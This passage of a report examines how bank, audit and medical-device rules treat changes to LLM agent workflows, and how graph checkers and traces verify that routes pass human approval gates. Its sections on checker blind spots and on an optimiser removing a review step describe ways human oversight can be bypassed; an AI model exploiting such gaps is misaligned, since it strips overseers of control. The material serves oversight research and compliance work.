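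Under SR 26-2, the bank decides whether a model change needs validation, taking into account the "frequency and scope of model changes" along with the model's purpose, its method and any limits on the data. The guidance does not explicitly require validation of every material change. Validation generally comes before first use, but an urgent business need can justify using a model before it is validated if the bank tells the people concerned about the model's limitations and adds controls, such as closer monitoring.

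The agencies also treat changing a model as a normal response to poor results. They say a bank should consider adjusting, recalibrating or redeveloping a model if its performance differs meaningfully from what the bank expected. This advice is hard to reconcile with a general rule against altering a validated system.

A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The provisions on model changes therefore don't apply to an LLM agent, whether the bank rewrites its prompt or changes the steps around it. The exclusion doesn't stop banks from using LLMs, whereas the draft European annex on medicines manufacturing would keep them out of critical work.

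SR 26-2 may still apply to other parts of the same workflow. If an agent calls a conventional credit-scoring model as a tool, that model remains subject to the guidance. Ordinary code that applies fixed rules is not a model under the guidance unless it is based on statistical, economic or financial theory. In a loan workflow that combines an LLM, fixed rules and a credit-scoring model, the guidance may apply only to the scoring model.

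Under the footnote, banks' own risk-management and governance practices should determine the controls for systems the guidance leaves out. The agencies can still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. The footnote would not protect a bank from such action if a new prompt led it to refuse loans unlawfully.

The American Banker opinion article *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that this leaves bankers to sort out the problems of agentic AI themselves. Sullivan & Cromwell see the revision as a whole as giving banks welcome discretion. These descriptions can both be accurate. Nothing in SR 26-2 stops a bank from letting an optimiser redesign a workflow, but the bank's compliance office can't use it to confirm that the testing was enough. A cautious office might therefore keep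 the workflow fixed, though this would be the bank's own policy.

### What bank supervisors have done since

In April the OCC wrote that the agencies would soon issue a request for information on model risk and on how banks use AI, including generative and agentic AI. Such a request imposes no duties. None appears to have come out by early December, as neither the OCC's *2026 bulletins* (2026) nor its *2026 news releases* (2026) includes one. The lists show a September proposal on managing the risks of outside suppliers, but that is a separate consultation.

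In the meantime, examiners have been asking banks about AI. *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Financial Express, described routine examinations in which the OCC and the Federal Reserve asked banks to map their use of AI in lending, identity checks and sanctions screening, and asked about human oversight and "kill switches" for shutting a system down. The report's unnamed sources said the regulators were not yet being prescriptive. In September an umbrella group of state regulators, whose members supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). By October banking regulators were stepping up their efforts to contain AI risks, according to *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as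 Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026).

On 4 November the OCC (2026) published a framework for its examiners that applies mainly to generative and agentic systems. Following a recent executive order, the framework uses "super intelligence" to mean what US law calls artificial intelligence, so it isn't limited to systems smarter than people.

Under the framework, the strength of a bank's controls depends on what could go wrong. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents. A bank may classify a system by the possible consequences of failure, how much authority the system has been given to act, and how closely people oversee it.

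According to Morrison Foerster's law firm summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may document what a system is for and what it is allowed to do, before deployment and again after a material change. The documents may cover which data and systems the agent can reach and when a person must review its work. The bank may also reassess the risk of each use after a material change, and review privacy again if the model, its provider, the data or the purpose changes.

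By these criteria, a bank that stops requiring a loan officer's approval has changed the degree of human oversight and probably has reason to reassess the workflow. Adding a second agent to check the arithmetic also changes the topology but may matter less. A new prompt could matter more than either if it changed which applicants the system refused.

Morrison Foerster stress that the framework sets no enforceable requirements or supervisory expectations for banks. Still, a bank that knows what its examiner is likely to ask has an incentive to prepare an answer.

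Banks seem to be keeping people involved without a specific rule requiring it. An OCC report described in Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks* found that banks were taking a "measured approach" to generative and agentic AI, generally with guardrails and human involvement. The OCC added that banks may consider expanding their use of these systems for material financial decisions.

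### What an auditor has to record

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for audits of companies listed in the United States. Its standard on documentation, AS 1215, builds its test around an experienced auditor who has had no previous connection with the engagement, meaning the audit of that particular client. From the file alone, this person must be able to understand:

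- what procedures the audit team carried out, when, and how extensively
- what the results were and what evidence the team obtained
- what conclusions the team reached
- who did the work and who reviewed it, with the dates

An experienced auditor in this sense has a reasonable understanding of auditing and has studied the client's industry, but need not know anything about LLMs. Even a complete file containing only a long prompt and a raw log of the model's output might therefore fail the test if such an auditor couldn't tell from it what the team had checked.

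AS 1215 requires that the reader be able to understand the work, but not that they be able to run the workflow again and get the same output. It also doesn't require a firm to use the same workflow on every client or in every year. Another PCAOB standard, AS 2301, requires auditors to make their choice of procedures somewhat unpredictable from year to year, partly so that a client's staff can't learn how to hide fraud. A firm can do this without redesigning its workflow, by visiting different sites or testing different accounts.

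The audit file, however, does become fixed. For audits of the 2026 financial year, a firm has 14 days after releasing its report to assemble the final set of documents. After that it may add material, provided it records the date, the reason and the name of whoever added it, but it may not delete anything. It must keep the file for seven years.

Other standards apply to the firm as a whole. The PCAOB's QC 1000 requires a firm to identify risks to the quality of its audits, respond to them, monitor whether the responses work and evaluate the whole system every year. That system includes the technology its audit teams use. The PCAOB adopted QC 1000 in 2024 to take effect on 15 December 2025, but in August 2025 postponed it to 15 December 2026. Many firms already follow a comparable international standard, ISQM 1, which took effect in December 2022 and requires them to obtain or develop, maintain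 and use appropriate technology. Under both standards, a firm must consider whether a change in its circumstances creates new risks to quality. Neither lists software changes that require a full retest.

In July 2024, PCAOB staff reported that the audit firms they had talked to were using generative AI mainly for administrative work and research, and that the people using it remained responsible for the results. In June 2025, the UK's Financial Reporting Council published guidance that works through a hypothetical AI tool for audits and discusses what auditors should document about such tools. The guidance creates no new requirements.

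Alongside the guidance, the FRC published a review of how the six largest UK audit firms approve automated tools before audit teams use them. It found that the firms generally did not formally monitor how the tools affected audit quality. Without that monitoring, a firm would struggle to show that a redesigned workflow or a new prompt was better than the old one.

### Three changes to an audit workflow

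An accounting firm is checking whether a manufacturer has recorded its sales in the right financial year. The manufacturer should count a sale on the day it delivers the goods, and its year ends on 31 December. One agent extracts delivery dates from shipping documents. A second compares them with the dates in the accounts and lists any mismatches. A staff auditor investigates the mismatches, and a manager reviews the auditor's work.

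| Change | Forbidden? | Fresh testing? | Documentation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reword the second agent's prompt | No | No specific rule, but the team needs reliable evidence | Yes, if the procedure changes |
| Replace the model behind both agents | No | No specific rule, but firm-level standards give reasons to test | Yes, as far as a reader needs it to understand the work |
| Remove the manager's review | Yes, unless a suitable person reviews the work elsewhere | Testing the agents does not replace the review | The file must name the reviewer and give the date |

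If the new prompt only asks for the mismatches as a table, the procedure is the same as before. But it might tell the agent to ignore date differences of up to three days, because clerks often enter sales slightly late. The agent would then leave out a sale recorded on 31 December and delivered on 2 January, even though that sale belongs in the next year. The team would then have changed what counts as an exception, and an outside reader would need to know about the tolerance to understand the test.

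If the firm changes the prompt after the agents have processed 250 of 400 sales, the file should also show which version was used for each sale. Otherwise a reader would think the team had applied one test to all 400. AS 1215 doesn't explicitly require the firm to keep the exact text of either prompt, although keeping both would be an easy way to show what happened.

A new model may make the results better or worse even if the description of the procedure stays the same. PCAOB standards require auditors to obtain sufficient and appropriate evidence, so the team needs a reason to trust the dates that the new model extracts. The firm could test it on shipping documents from a finished audit, where staff have already confirmed the dates. The standards let the firm decide how many documents to use, what error rate to accept, and whether to test the model once centrally or have each audit team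 test it.

The review step is different because the standards require people to supervise an audit. The partner in charge, or others the partner assigns, must review the team members' work. If nobody reviews the staff auditor's work, the firm breaks that rule, and the file cannot show who the reviewer was. Another PCAOB standard, AS 1220, requires a reviewer from outside the team to approve the release of the audit report. An optimiser that removed either review to save time would produce a workflow the firm could not lawfully use for a listed company's audit.

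No PCAOB standard, however, would forbid the firm from removing a third agent's review, if the workflow had one, provided the remaining work still produced enough reliable evidence. The firm could also merge the two existing agents or let software search for a better arrangement of them. It would still have to keep the required human reviews and describe in each client's file the procedure the team actually used.

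## What medical rules require when a workflow changes

Hong and colleagues describe costly revalidation, and medical-device law comes closer to requiring it than the US rules for banks and auditors do. A manufacturer that makes a significant change to an authorised device may need the regulator's agreement before selling the new version. But this applies only to software that counts as a medical device, and many healthcare workflows don't.

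In the United States, Congress excluded administrative support software for health facilities from medical device law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). The insurance-approval workflow probably falls under this exclusion because it prepares requests for payment, so a clinic could probably rearrange it without asking the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices. Congress also excluded some software that advises health professionals, provided, among other conditions, that they can review the basis for its recommendations.

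### Why device law favours a stable product

The FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged in use. It has authorised roughly 1,450 AI-enabled devices, most of them through the 510(k) route, which requires the manufacturer to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence. In both cases, the manufacturer's evidence is about a particular version of the device.

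A 510(k) device needs a new submission if a change could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness, or if its intended use undergoes a major change. The threshold is lower for a device with premarket approval, which generally needs a supplementary application for any change that affects safety or effectiveness. The manufacturer records lesser changes in its quality system, the procedures it follows to design, make and check its devices.

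These tests apply to changes in prompts and topology alike. Suppose a company sells an app that tells patients how soon they need to see a doctor. One agent asks about symptoms, a second rates the urgency and a third drafts advice, which a nurse checks before the patient sees it. A new prompt that made the second agent treat chest pain as less urgent could significantly affect safety, even though the topology stayed the same. Adding a step that prints the date on the advice would change the topology, but the company would probably only have to record the change.

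### Changes that FDA approves in advance

In December 2022 Congress gave device manufacturers a legal way to avoid repeated submissions, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes future changes in the plan when it applies to sell the device. If FDA authorises the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each one.

FDA published final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024, in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), and issued the current version of the guidance (2025) the following August. Both recommend the same three parts, which for the app might look like this:

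| Part of the plan | What the manufacturer sets out | Example for the urgency agent |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change, the reason for it and the performance it should reach | Retrain the model once a year on new cases from the same kinds of patients |
| Modification protocol | The data, tests, pass marks and release procedure | Test on cases from other hospitals, and release the update only if it misses no more emergencies than the current version |
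| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, and how the tests control the risks | Retraining may improve ratings overall but worsen them for older patients, so report results by age |

The 2024 text gives three kinds of change that may be suitable. The first is improving a model's performance by retraining it on new data of the same type. The second is changing the device's inputs, such as accepting images from a new make of scanner. The third is a limited change in how the device is used, such as use in a particular subgroup of its intended patients.

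Every change must keep the device within its intended use. FDA also thinks most changes to the conditions or patients a device is for would be hard to assess in advance. It recommends that manufacturers propose only a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test. Software may apply updates automatically if FDA agrees, and FDA suggests that manufacturers limit what these updates can do.

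Departing from an authorised plan would generally make the device legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", which would allow FDA to act against it by seizure or injunction. Changing the plan will usually require a new submission, so a company couldn't simply widen the agreed limits if an optimiser found a better workflow just outside them.

### Could a plan cover an automatic search?

The FDA's list of suitable changes doesn't include changes to prompts or to the order of steps, but the FDA says the list isn't complete. A manufacturer would have to persuade the agency that an automatic search over prompts or step order is specific enough to count as a planned modification.

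Retraining is a useful precedent because nobody knows in advance what weights it will produce, so the plan describes the data, the method and the required performance. The app company could describe a prompt search in the same way. Software might reword the urgency agent's prompt twice a year, trying at most 50 versions, without changing the agent's tools or the four urgency ratings it can give. The chosen version would have to meet the earlier 1% standard by recognising all of 299 new emergency cases. The plan would also have to limit false alarms, because a prompt that rated every patient an emergency would pass that test.

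FDA wants test data kept separate from development data, as in the draft Annex 22. It also says test data should generally come from different sites, so the 299 emergencies should come from hospitals that contributed no data to the search.

The precedent is limited, however, because retraining as FDA describes it improves performance on the same task, while a new prompt can change the task. An agent told to be more helpful might start recommending painkillers as well as rating urgency, which could alter the device's intended use. The company could prevent this by restricting the agent's output to the four ratings, but it couldn't restrict the advice-writing agent so tightly.

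A small structural search might be easier to describe. Suppose the company allowed three optional links: one showing the advice agent the patient's original answers, one showing the nurse those answers, and one showing the nurse the urgency agent's reasons. As in the insurance workflow, that gives eight possible graphs. The company could list them all, explain the purpose of each link and specify a test for each graph. FDA must assess every modification in a plan, and it could realistically review eight graphs.

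A regulator couldn't review every possible wording of a prompt, or every program that an optimiser such as AFlow might write. Because a plan depends on how precisely the manufacturer can specify a change, prompts may be no easier to change than structure here, contrary to the usual assumption.

The guidance doesn't make clear how many candidates would be too many, or whether describing a search method is specific enough. FDA encourages manufacturers to discuss a plan with its reviewers before applying. If a manufacturer proposes an ambitious plan and then withdraws it, FDA may still authorise the device.

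### How often manufacturers use these plans

Few manufacturers have taken up the option. Patryk Dabek and colleagues identified 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, and only 43 of them (5.4%) had an authorised plan. They published the results in a letter in JAMA Health Forum, which Eglovitch (2026) covers in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*.

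Dabek and colleagues also checked whether each plan listed the modifications, gave a protocol for making them, assessed their impact and included arrangements for notifying users. They found all four elements in 72% of the plans. They call the low uptake a possible "missed opportunity" and say the barriers have not been identified.

The 5.4% doesn't measure how many manufacturers changed their devices, because some may have made only minor changes and others may have filed new submissions. Manufacturers also had no final guidance for about two of the three years. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's client alert, dates the first plans to 2020, so the idea wasn't entirely new.

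There is even less experience with LLMs. The Congressional Research Service wrote in June 2026 that FDA did not appear to have authorised any device that uses generative AI. MedTech Dive later reported that no device on the market used generative AI "in a regulated way". Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices authorised, disagrees in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), pointing to a product from UpDoc that FDA cleared in December 2025.

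Innolitics says UpDoc's device uses an LLM for conversation but follows a deterministic protocol. The disagreement may therefore be about whether a device counts as generative AI if its LLM only handles the conversation. If Innolitics is right, UpDoc got an LLM through device review by putting a conversational layer around a fixed procedure. That fits the idea that regulation encourages fixed workflows, although UpDoc may also have wanted the protocol for reliability.

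### FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

On 18 August 2026 FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, that deals with prompts and agents more directly. It is not draft or final guidance. FDA says the paper proposes no policy changes and doesn't communicate what the agency will expect from manufacturers. The paper also leaves open whether its ideas would need new legislation.

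FDA took comments until 19 October and received more than 500, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, a report from a professional society for regulatory specialists. Covington thinks formal policy could be months or years away. FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but the main guidance came years later.

#### The two-axis risk framework

FDA is considering a framework that places each software function on two axes. One measures how independently the function acts, and the other how much harm could result if someone relied on a wrong output. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four positions on the first axis:

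- information that doesn't direct anyone to act, such as a score for the risk of a future heart problem
- information that directs action, such as strong advice to seek emergency care
- action under a health professional's supervision
- fully autonomous action

Starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke is riskier than prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat, even with similar supervision, because a mistake could do more harm.

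Structural changes and new prompts can both move a function along the first axis. If a workflow drafts prescriptions for a doctor to approve, removing the approval step makes the workflow fully autonomous. A new prompt that makes an information tool's answers more specific and personal could turn them into instructions. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that this can happen even if the tool avoids words such as "should". Adding "talk to your doctor" may not make the answer less directive.

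In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the general approach but objects that FDA gives no consistent basis for placing a device on either axis. It also fears that small differences in classification could lead to very different regulatory burdens, so that companies design around the boundaries instead of the actual risk. For instance, a company might add a hurried human sign-off to a prescribing workflow so that it counts as supervised.

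#### Testing software with open-ended inputs

Manufacturers have traditionally tested software on a representative sample of its inputs and outputs. FDA writes that for generative AI, the range of both "may be too large for such testing to be practical" (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). This also weakens the 299-case calculation, which depends on a representative sample.

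The FDA is considering an approach modelled on the assessment of clinicians, who qualify without being tested on every possible patient. A manufacturer would first test particular abilities, such as recognising an emergency or knowing when to defer to a professional. According to Innolitics, some tests would repeat the same case, reword it or reorder its facts. Agents would also have to recognise when a tool had failed and stop for a person before doing anything irreversible.

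The manufacturer would then confirm the results under realistic conditions. One option is shadow deployment, in which the device runs alongside real care without affecting it. The FDA doesn't expect every device to need a new clinical trial.

The FDA would evaluate the finished device as patients or clinicians use it, not just the underlying model. The law firm WSGR notes that prompts, document retrieval, safeguards and workflow design may all affect performance. Under this approach, approving a graph without its prompts would leave part of the device untested, which supports the stricter view that organisations should control both.

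#### What FDA says about modifications

The FDA recognises that changes to a generative AI device may involve its model, prompts, retrieval methods, safeguards or orchestration logic (the code that determines which step runs next). It doesn't suggest that changes to prompts need less scrutiny than changes to orchestration logic.

After a change, a manufacturer could repeat the tests from the original application and compare the results. WSGR describes a version in which the manufacturer would retest on a schedule and after certain events, such as a change to the model or deployment architecture. The discussion paper raises predetermined plans as one way to manage changes, but FDA acknowledges that changes to generative AI may be hard to specify fully in advance.

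FDA hasn't decided which changes would need its permission. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes options ranging from recording the change in the manufacturer's quality system to getting FDA authorisation before it takes effect. FDA also asks how manufacturers should detect changes that an outside supplier makes to its model.

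Innolitics strongly favours FDA accepting more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards, arguing that a study before launch covers only one version and one group of patients. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, is more doubtful, writing that FDA has allowed for such a trade in earlier guidance but has been reluctant to accept it in practice. Lenz also notes that current quality rules require new checks when a manufacturer changes the design, but a generative AI device's performance can drift without any deliberate change. Keeping the graph and prompts fixed therefore wouldn't remove the need for monitoring.

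### Substantial modification under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, also allows for changes that a provider plans in advance. A provider of a high-risk AI system must put it through a conformity assessment before selling it, to show that it meets requirements such as accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. An AI medical device counts as high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it.

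A "substantial modification" triggers a new assessment. Article 3 defines this as a change, made after the system goes on sale or into use, that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance with the requirements or alter its intended purpose. Neither this definition nor the US test for significant changes distinguishes a change to a prompt from a change to a link.

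Article 43 adds that changes to a system that continues to learn after it goes on sale don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. A workflow that receives new prompts only between releases might not count as continuing to learn. But the general definition of a substantial change already excludes changes planned in the original assessment, so the provider could probably rely on that definition instead.

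If the app company documented its prompt search from the start, a new prompt within the agreed limits would probably not need another conformity assessment. An unplanned change that hid the patient's answers from the nurse might need one, because it could weaken human oversight. Article 25 also gives a customer that substantially modifies a high-risk system the responsibilities of a provider. A hospital that bought the app and used its own optimiser to rearrange the steps could therefore take on the manufacturer's duties.

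These duties don't yet apply to medical devices. The Act as passed set 2 August 2027 as the start date for AI in regulated products, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to 2 August 2028 at the latest. The EU's draft rules on AI in medicines manufacturing are separate.

### Removing a physician's approval in stages

A regulator could also agree in advance to the removal of an approval gate, for example by allowing an AI to issue acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit.

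In this hypothetical case, the AI could choose only from a short list of creams and gels, and the physician's role would shrink in stages:

| Patients | What a physician does |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews the AI's decisions afterwards |
| After the 500th | Checks a weekly sample |

Removing the approval gate after the 100th patient would change the topology while the system was in use. A physician could still find a mistake after that, but only once the AI had issued the prescription. Under the FDA's proposed framework, this would move the system from supervised to autonomous action.

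Even if the physician found no errors in the first 100 prescriptions, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. After 500 prescriptions without an error, the upper limit would fall to about 0.6%. The short list would reduce the harm from choosing the wrong acne treatment, but it wouldn't help a patient whose skin condition the AI had mistaken for acne.

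## Whether a fixed workflow makes results auditable and repeatable

Bank supervisors, audit inspectors and medical regulators judge a workflow largely by records and tests of what it has already done. That evidence is most useful if the workflow would behave similarly in future runs. Hong and colleagues cite reproducibility as one reason to keep a workflow fixed, but a fixed workflow guarantees only that each run follows an approved route, not that it produces the same result.

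### Repeating the steps, the text and the decision

Suppose the clinic processes an insurance request on Monday and again on Tuesday, with the same medical record and policy. The two runs can match in their steps, their text or their decisions.

| What matches | In the insurance workflow | Does a fixed graph guarantee it? |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | The coverage, necessity and risk agents run in that order, and then the nurse reviews the result | Yes, unless the graph branches |
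| Text | The necessity agent writes the same explanation, word for word | No |
| Decision | The necessity agent finds both times that the patient qualifies | No |

In a workflow with branches, a model's answer often determines the route. In the hospital workflow that Joshi and Rudow tested, the worker agent labels a chatbot's answer, and the label determines whether the case goes on to other agents. If the worker labels the same answer safe on Monday and uncertain on Tuesday, only Tuesday's run includes the triage step, even though both runs follow the approved graph.

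Two runs can also reach the same decision in different words, which is often good enough. For example, a patient cares whether the clinic sends the request, not how the necessity agent worded its reasoning.

A small chance of a changed decision at each step adds up over a workflow. Say there are five steps, and each repeats its decision with probability 0.98, independently of the others:

0.98⁵ ≈ 0.904

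All five decisions then match in about 90% of reruns. If the clinic reran a year's 40,000 requests through such a workflow, about 3,800 would have at least one changed decision. For all five to match in 99% of reruns, each step would have to repeat its decision about 99.8% of the time.

Real steps aren't independent. Changes tend to cluster on the same borderline requests, and if all five steps always changed together, 98% of reruns would match at every step. But a changed early decision gives the later agents different input, which makes them more likely to change their decisions. A later step can also cancel an earlier change, for instance if the nurse approves the request both times.

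A repeatable decision may still be wrong. If the necessity agent wrongly rejects a doctor's letter as proof of physiotherapy, a perfectly repeatable workflow will reject it every time.

### Why an LLM's text varies without random sampling

An LLM writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a score for every possible next token and normally picks among the best ones partly at random. Developers can turn this sampling off so that the model always picks the highest-scoring token. The same request would then always produce the same text if the arithmetic were exact.

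Computers round their results, however, and the rounded total can depend on the order in which they add the numbers. A computer that keeps four significant figures, for example, rounds 1,000 + 0.4 to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 1,000 + 0.8 rounds to 1,001.

Each of an LLM's scores comes from many sums like this. A provider's server usually processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the order in which the software adds numbers may depend on the batch's size. The same request can therefore get slightly different scores when the server is busy than when it is quiet. This usually makes no difference, because the top-scoring token is well ahead of the rest. But if two tokens are nearly tied, a small change can switch which one ranks first, and everything the model writes afterwards builds on the new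 token.

Longer answers have more chances to differ between runs. If each token had a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing between runs, a 500-token answer would differ somewhere in about 39% of reruns. Most of those differences might be harmless changes of wording, so the decision can stay the same much more often than the exact text does.

Some variation comes from outside the model. The policy database may have changed since Monday. Parallel steps can also interfere with one another, as Chen and colleagues found in an example workflow from NVIDIA's NeMo Agent Toolkit. Several steps summarised documents at the same time and wrote their summaries to one shared list, but the workflow had no rule for combining them. When two steps finished together, either one summary silently overwrote the other or the program stopped with an error. The final result of such a workflow could vary even if every agent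 wrote the same text each time.

### How much one fixed workflow varied

Joshi and Rudow ran each set-up five times on the same 112 cases, using GPT-5. Random sampling was on, so their results include variation from sampling as well as any caused by rounding.

| Set-up | Accuracy (95% confidence interval) | Unsafe answers passed as safe, per run |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 69.8% ± 1.8 | 0.2 ± 0.6 |
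| Fixed graph, one answer per agent | 88.0% ± 2.3 | 1.0 ± 1.5 |
| Fixed graph, three answers per agent | 84.8% ± 0.8 | 0.6 ± 0.7 |
| Fixed graph, five answers per agent | 84.3% ± 1.5 | 0.6 ± 0.7 |

When each agent answered once, the fixed graph's accuracy varied from run to run at least as much as the single agent's. The number of dangerous mistakes also varied. The average was one per run of the 112 cases, but an inspector who reran them once could see none or more than one.

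These figures describe overall accuracy and don't show how often a particular case got the same label twice. At 88% accuracy, each run gets about 13 cases wrong. Two runs that get the same 13 wrong in the same way agree on every case, while two runs whose mistakes don't overlap disagree on 26 cases and agree on only 77% of cases. An organisation has to compare runs case by case to find out how repeatable its decisions are.

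Taking a majority vote among several outputs makes a decision more repeatable. Suppose an agent labels a borderline answer "safe" 80% of the time and "unsafe" otherwise. If each run uses one output, two runs agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). If each run takes the majority of five outputs, it returns "safe" about 94% of the time, so two runs agree about 89% of the time.

In Joshi and Rudow's test, the accuracy intervals were narrower with voting over three or five answers, although five repeats are too few to measure the spread well. Average accuracy was also three to four percentage points lower. Voting makes an agent's usual answer more likely to win, even when that answer is wrong.

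### Pinned models, deterministic inference and stored traces

Pinning a dated model version should keep updates from changing an organisation's results until the provider retires that version. In Nandi and colleagues' *SOP-Bench* tests, an agent using the ReAct method completed 68.7% of tasks correctly with Claude 4 Sonnet and 63.3% with the newer Claude 4.5 Sonnet. A simpler agent, which calls tools without writing out its reasoning between calls, scored 67.8% and 67.5% with the same models. An upgrade that hardly affects one set-up can therefore make another noticeably worse. Pinning the version doesn't stop the variation caused by batching, however.

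Deterministic inference prevents batching from changing the output. The software adds numbers in the same order no matter how many other requests the server is handling, so the same input on the same hardware gives the same text. Developers can keep random sampling on if they save and reuse the seed, the number from which the software generates its random choices. Deterministic inference is usually slower, and the organisation must either run the model itself or find a provider that offers it.

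Deterministic inference also doesn't guarantee similar outputs for similar inputs. If two patients have equivalent records but one doctor writes "physio" and the other "physiotherapy", the model may treat them differently, and it will repeat that difference on every run. To check whether the clinic treats similar patients alike, a reviewer has to test variations of the same case, because an exact rerun can't show this.

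The organisation can also keep a full trace of the original run, including the exact prompts, outputs and model version, instead of trying to recreate it. A reviewer can then feed the stored outputs through the workflow's ordinary code and confirm that they lead to the recorded route, without calling a model. Nandi and colleagues do something similar with tools in *SOP-Bench*, where stored responses replace live systems so that a rerun doesn't depend on a changing database. US audit standards require that an outsider be able to understand the work, not rerun it, so a good trace may be more useful to an accounting firm than deterministic inference.

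The trace includes the necessity agent's written explanation, which may not reflect how the model reached its verdict. The trace also can't show what the agent would have decided if the record had been slightly different. Because it contains the patient's medical details, the clinic has to protect it as carefully as the record itself.

### Proving that every route passes the approval gate

*Agentproof*, the graph-checking tool, can prove that certain routes through a workflow don't exist. No number of successful reruns can prove that, because a rare route might never come up. The tool works with four common frameworks, reading the graph from the workflow's code and labelling each step by type, such as a model call, a tool or a person.

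Suppose the insurance workflow has a fifth step, v₅, which sends the request to the insurer. A developer has also added a shortcut from the risk check straight to v₅ for requests with no flagged risk:

E = {(v₁, v₂), (v₂, v₃), (v₃, v₄), (v₄, v₅), (v₃, v₅)}

The check for an approval gate works like this:

1. The clinic names the sensitive action, which is submitting a request.
2. The software finds the steps that can perform that action (v₅) and the steps where a person acts (v₄).
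3. It deletes v₄ and every link to or from it, which leaves (v₁, v₂), (v₂, v₃) and (v₃, v₅).
4. It starts at v₁ and follows the remaining links, marking each step it can reach.
5. It reaches v₅, so the check fails. The software reports the route v₁ → v₂ → v₃ → v₅ as the one that avoids the nurse.

Without the shortcut, the search stops at v₃ and the check passes. This proves that every route to the insurer goes through the nurse, because a route that avoided the nurse would use none of the deleted links and the search would find it. All of *Agentproof*'s structural checks together took about a tenth of a second on a graph of 5,000 steps.

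This check is optional, so the clinic has to ask for it. The basic version only checks that the graph contains a human step, so the workflow with the shortcut would pass because the nurse's step still exists.

Even the full check leaves gaps that matter to an auditor. It shows that a request reaches the nurse, but not that the nurse approved it. If the link from v₄ to v₅ also carried declined requests, the workflow would still pass. It would also pass if an agent were added between the nurse and the insurer to tidy up the wording, although that agent could change what the nurse had signed.

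*Agentproof* may also misjudge which steps involve a person. In workflows built with LangGraph, one of the four frameworks, it looks for "human" in a step's name, so it would mistake a nurse's step called "nurse_review" for a model call and raise a false alarm. It would presumably also mistake a model call named "human_review" for a step involving a person.

*Agentproof* can also check rules about the order of events, but a rule's name can be misleading. For example, its "Deploy approval" rule requires approval after a software release, and the tool records a violation only if a second release happens before any approval. A workflow that released software once and never got approval would comply. Whoever approves the rules therefore needs to read their formal definitions.

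### Faults that software found in real workflows

*Agentproof* tests its tool on 18 workflows written by the tool's developers, who included typical faults on purpose. Five had a structural fault, such as a dead end, and ten had no human step. The test shows that the tool can detect such faults, but not how common they are.

Chen and colleagues built a checker called APSIS and ran it on workflows from more than 40 open-source agent projects. It found 36 previously unknown bugs in 21 code repositories. The maintainers fixed 33 of them and confirmed the other three.

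Some of these bugs would worry an auditor. One workflow sent out an agent's final refinements to an answer without passing them through the reviewer. In another, customers shared one memory store because the code chose the store when it built the workflow instead of choosing one for each customer. A third set a limit on how many times a loop could run, but the program could never reach the line that enforced it. Several of the bugs were in the frameworks' own examples, which developers copy into their products. Hospitals and banks rarely publish their workflows, so we can't tell from these bugs how often theirs contain similar faults.

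Chen and colleagues also measured accuracy on 135 faulty workflows from public bug reports, each paired with its repaired version:

| Method | Faulty workflows caught | Repaired workflows wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Frameworks' built-in checks | 0% | 0% |
| APSIS | 84% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 as reviewer | 80% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 as reviewer | 77% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V4 as reviewer | 88% | 67% |

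The LLM reviewers found about as many faults as APSIS, but they also flagged roughly half or more of the repaired workflows. An organisation that relied on such a reviewer would have to investigate many false alarms.

APSIS did well partly because it checks how steps behave, such as which inputs they need and how they combine data. When Chen and colleagues limited it to checking workflows' structure, it detected only 50% of the faulty ones. The full version still missed 16%, so a workflow that passes may still have faults.

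Neither a graph check nor a log can show whether an agent did its job correctly. In Nandi and colleagues' tests, a ReAct agent using Claude 4 Opus finished 99% of content-moderation tasks but gave the right answer in only 27%. A graph check would pass such a workflow, and a log would show nearly every task as complete.

### Whether agents follow a graph better than written instructions

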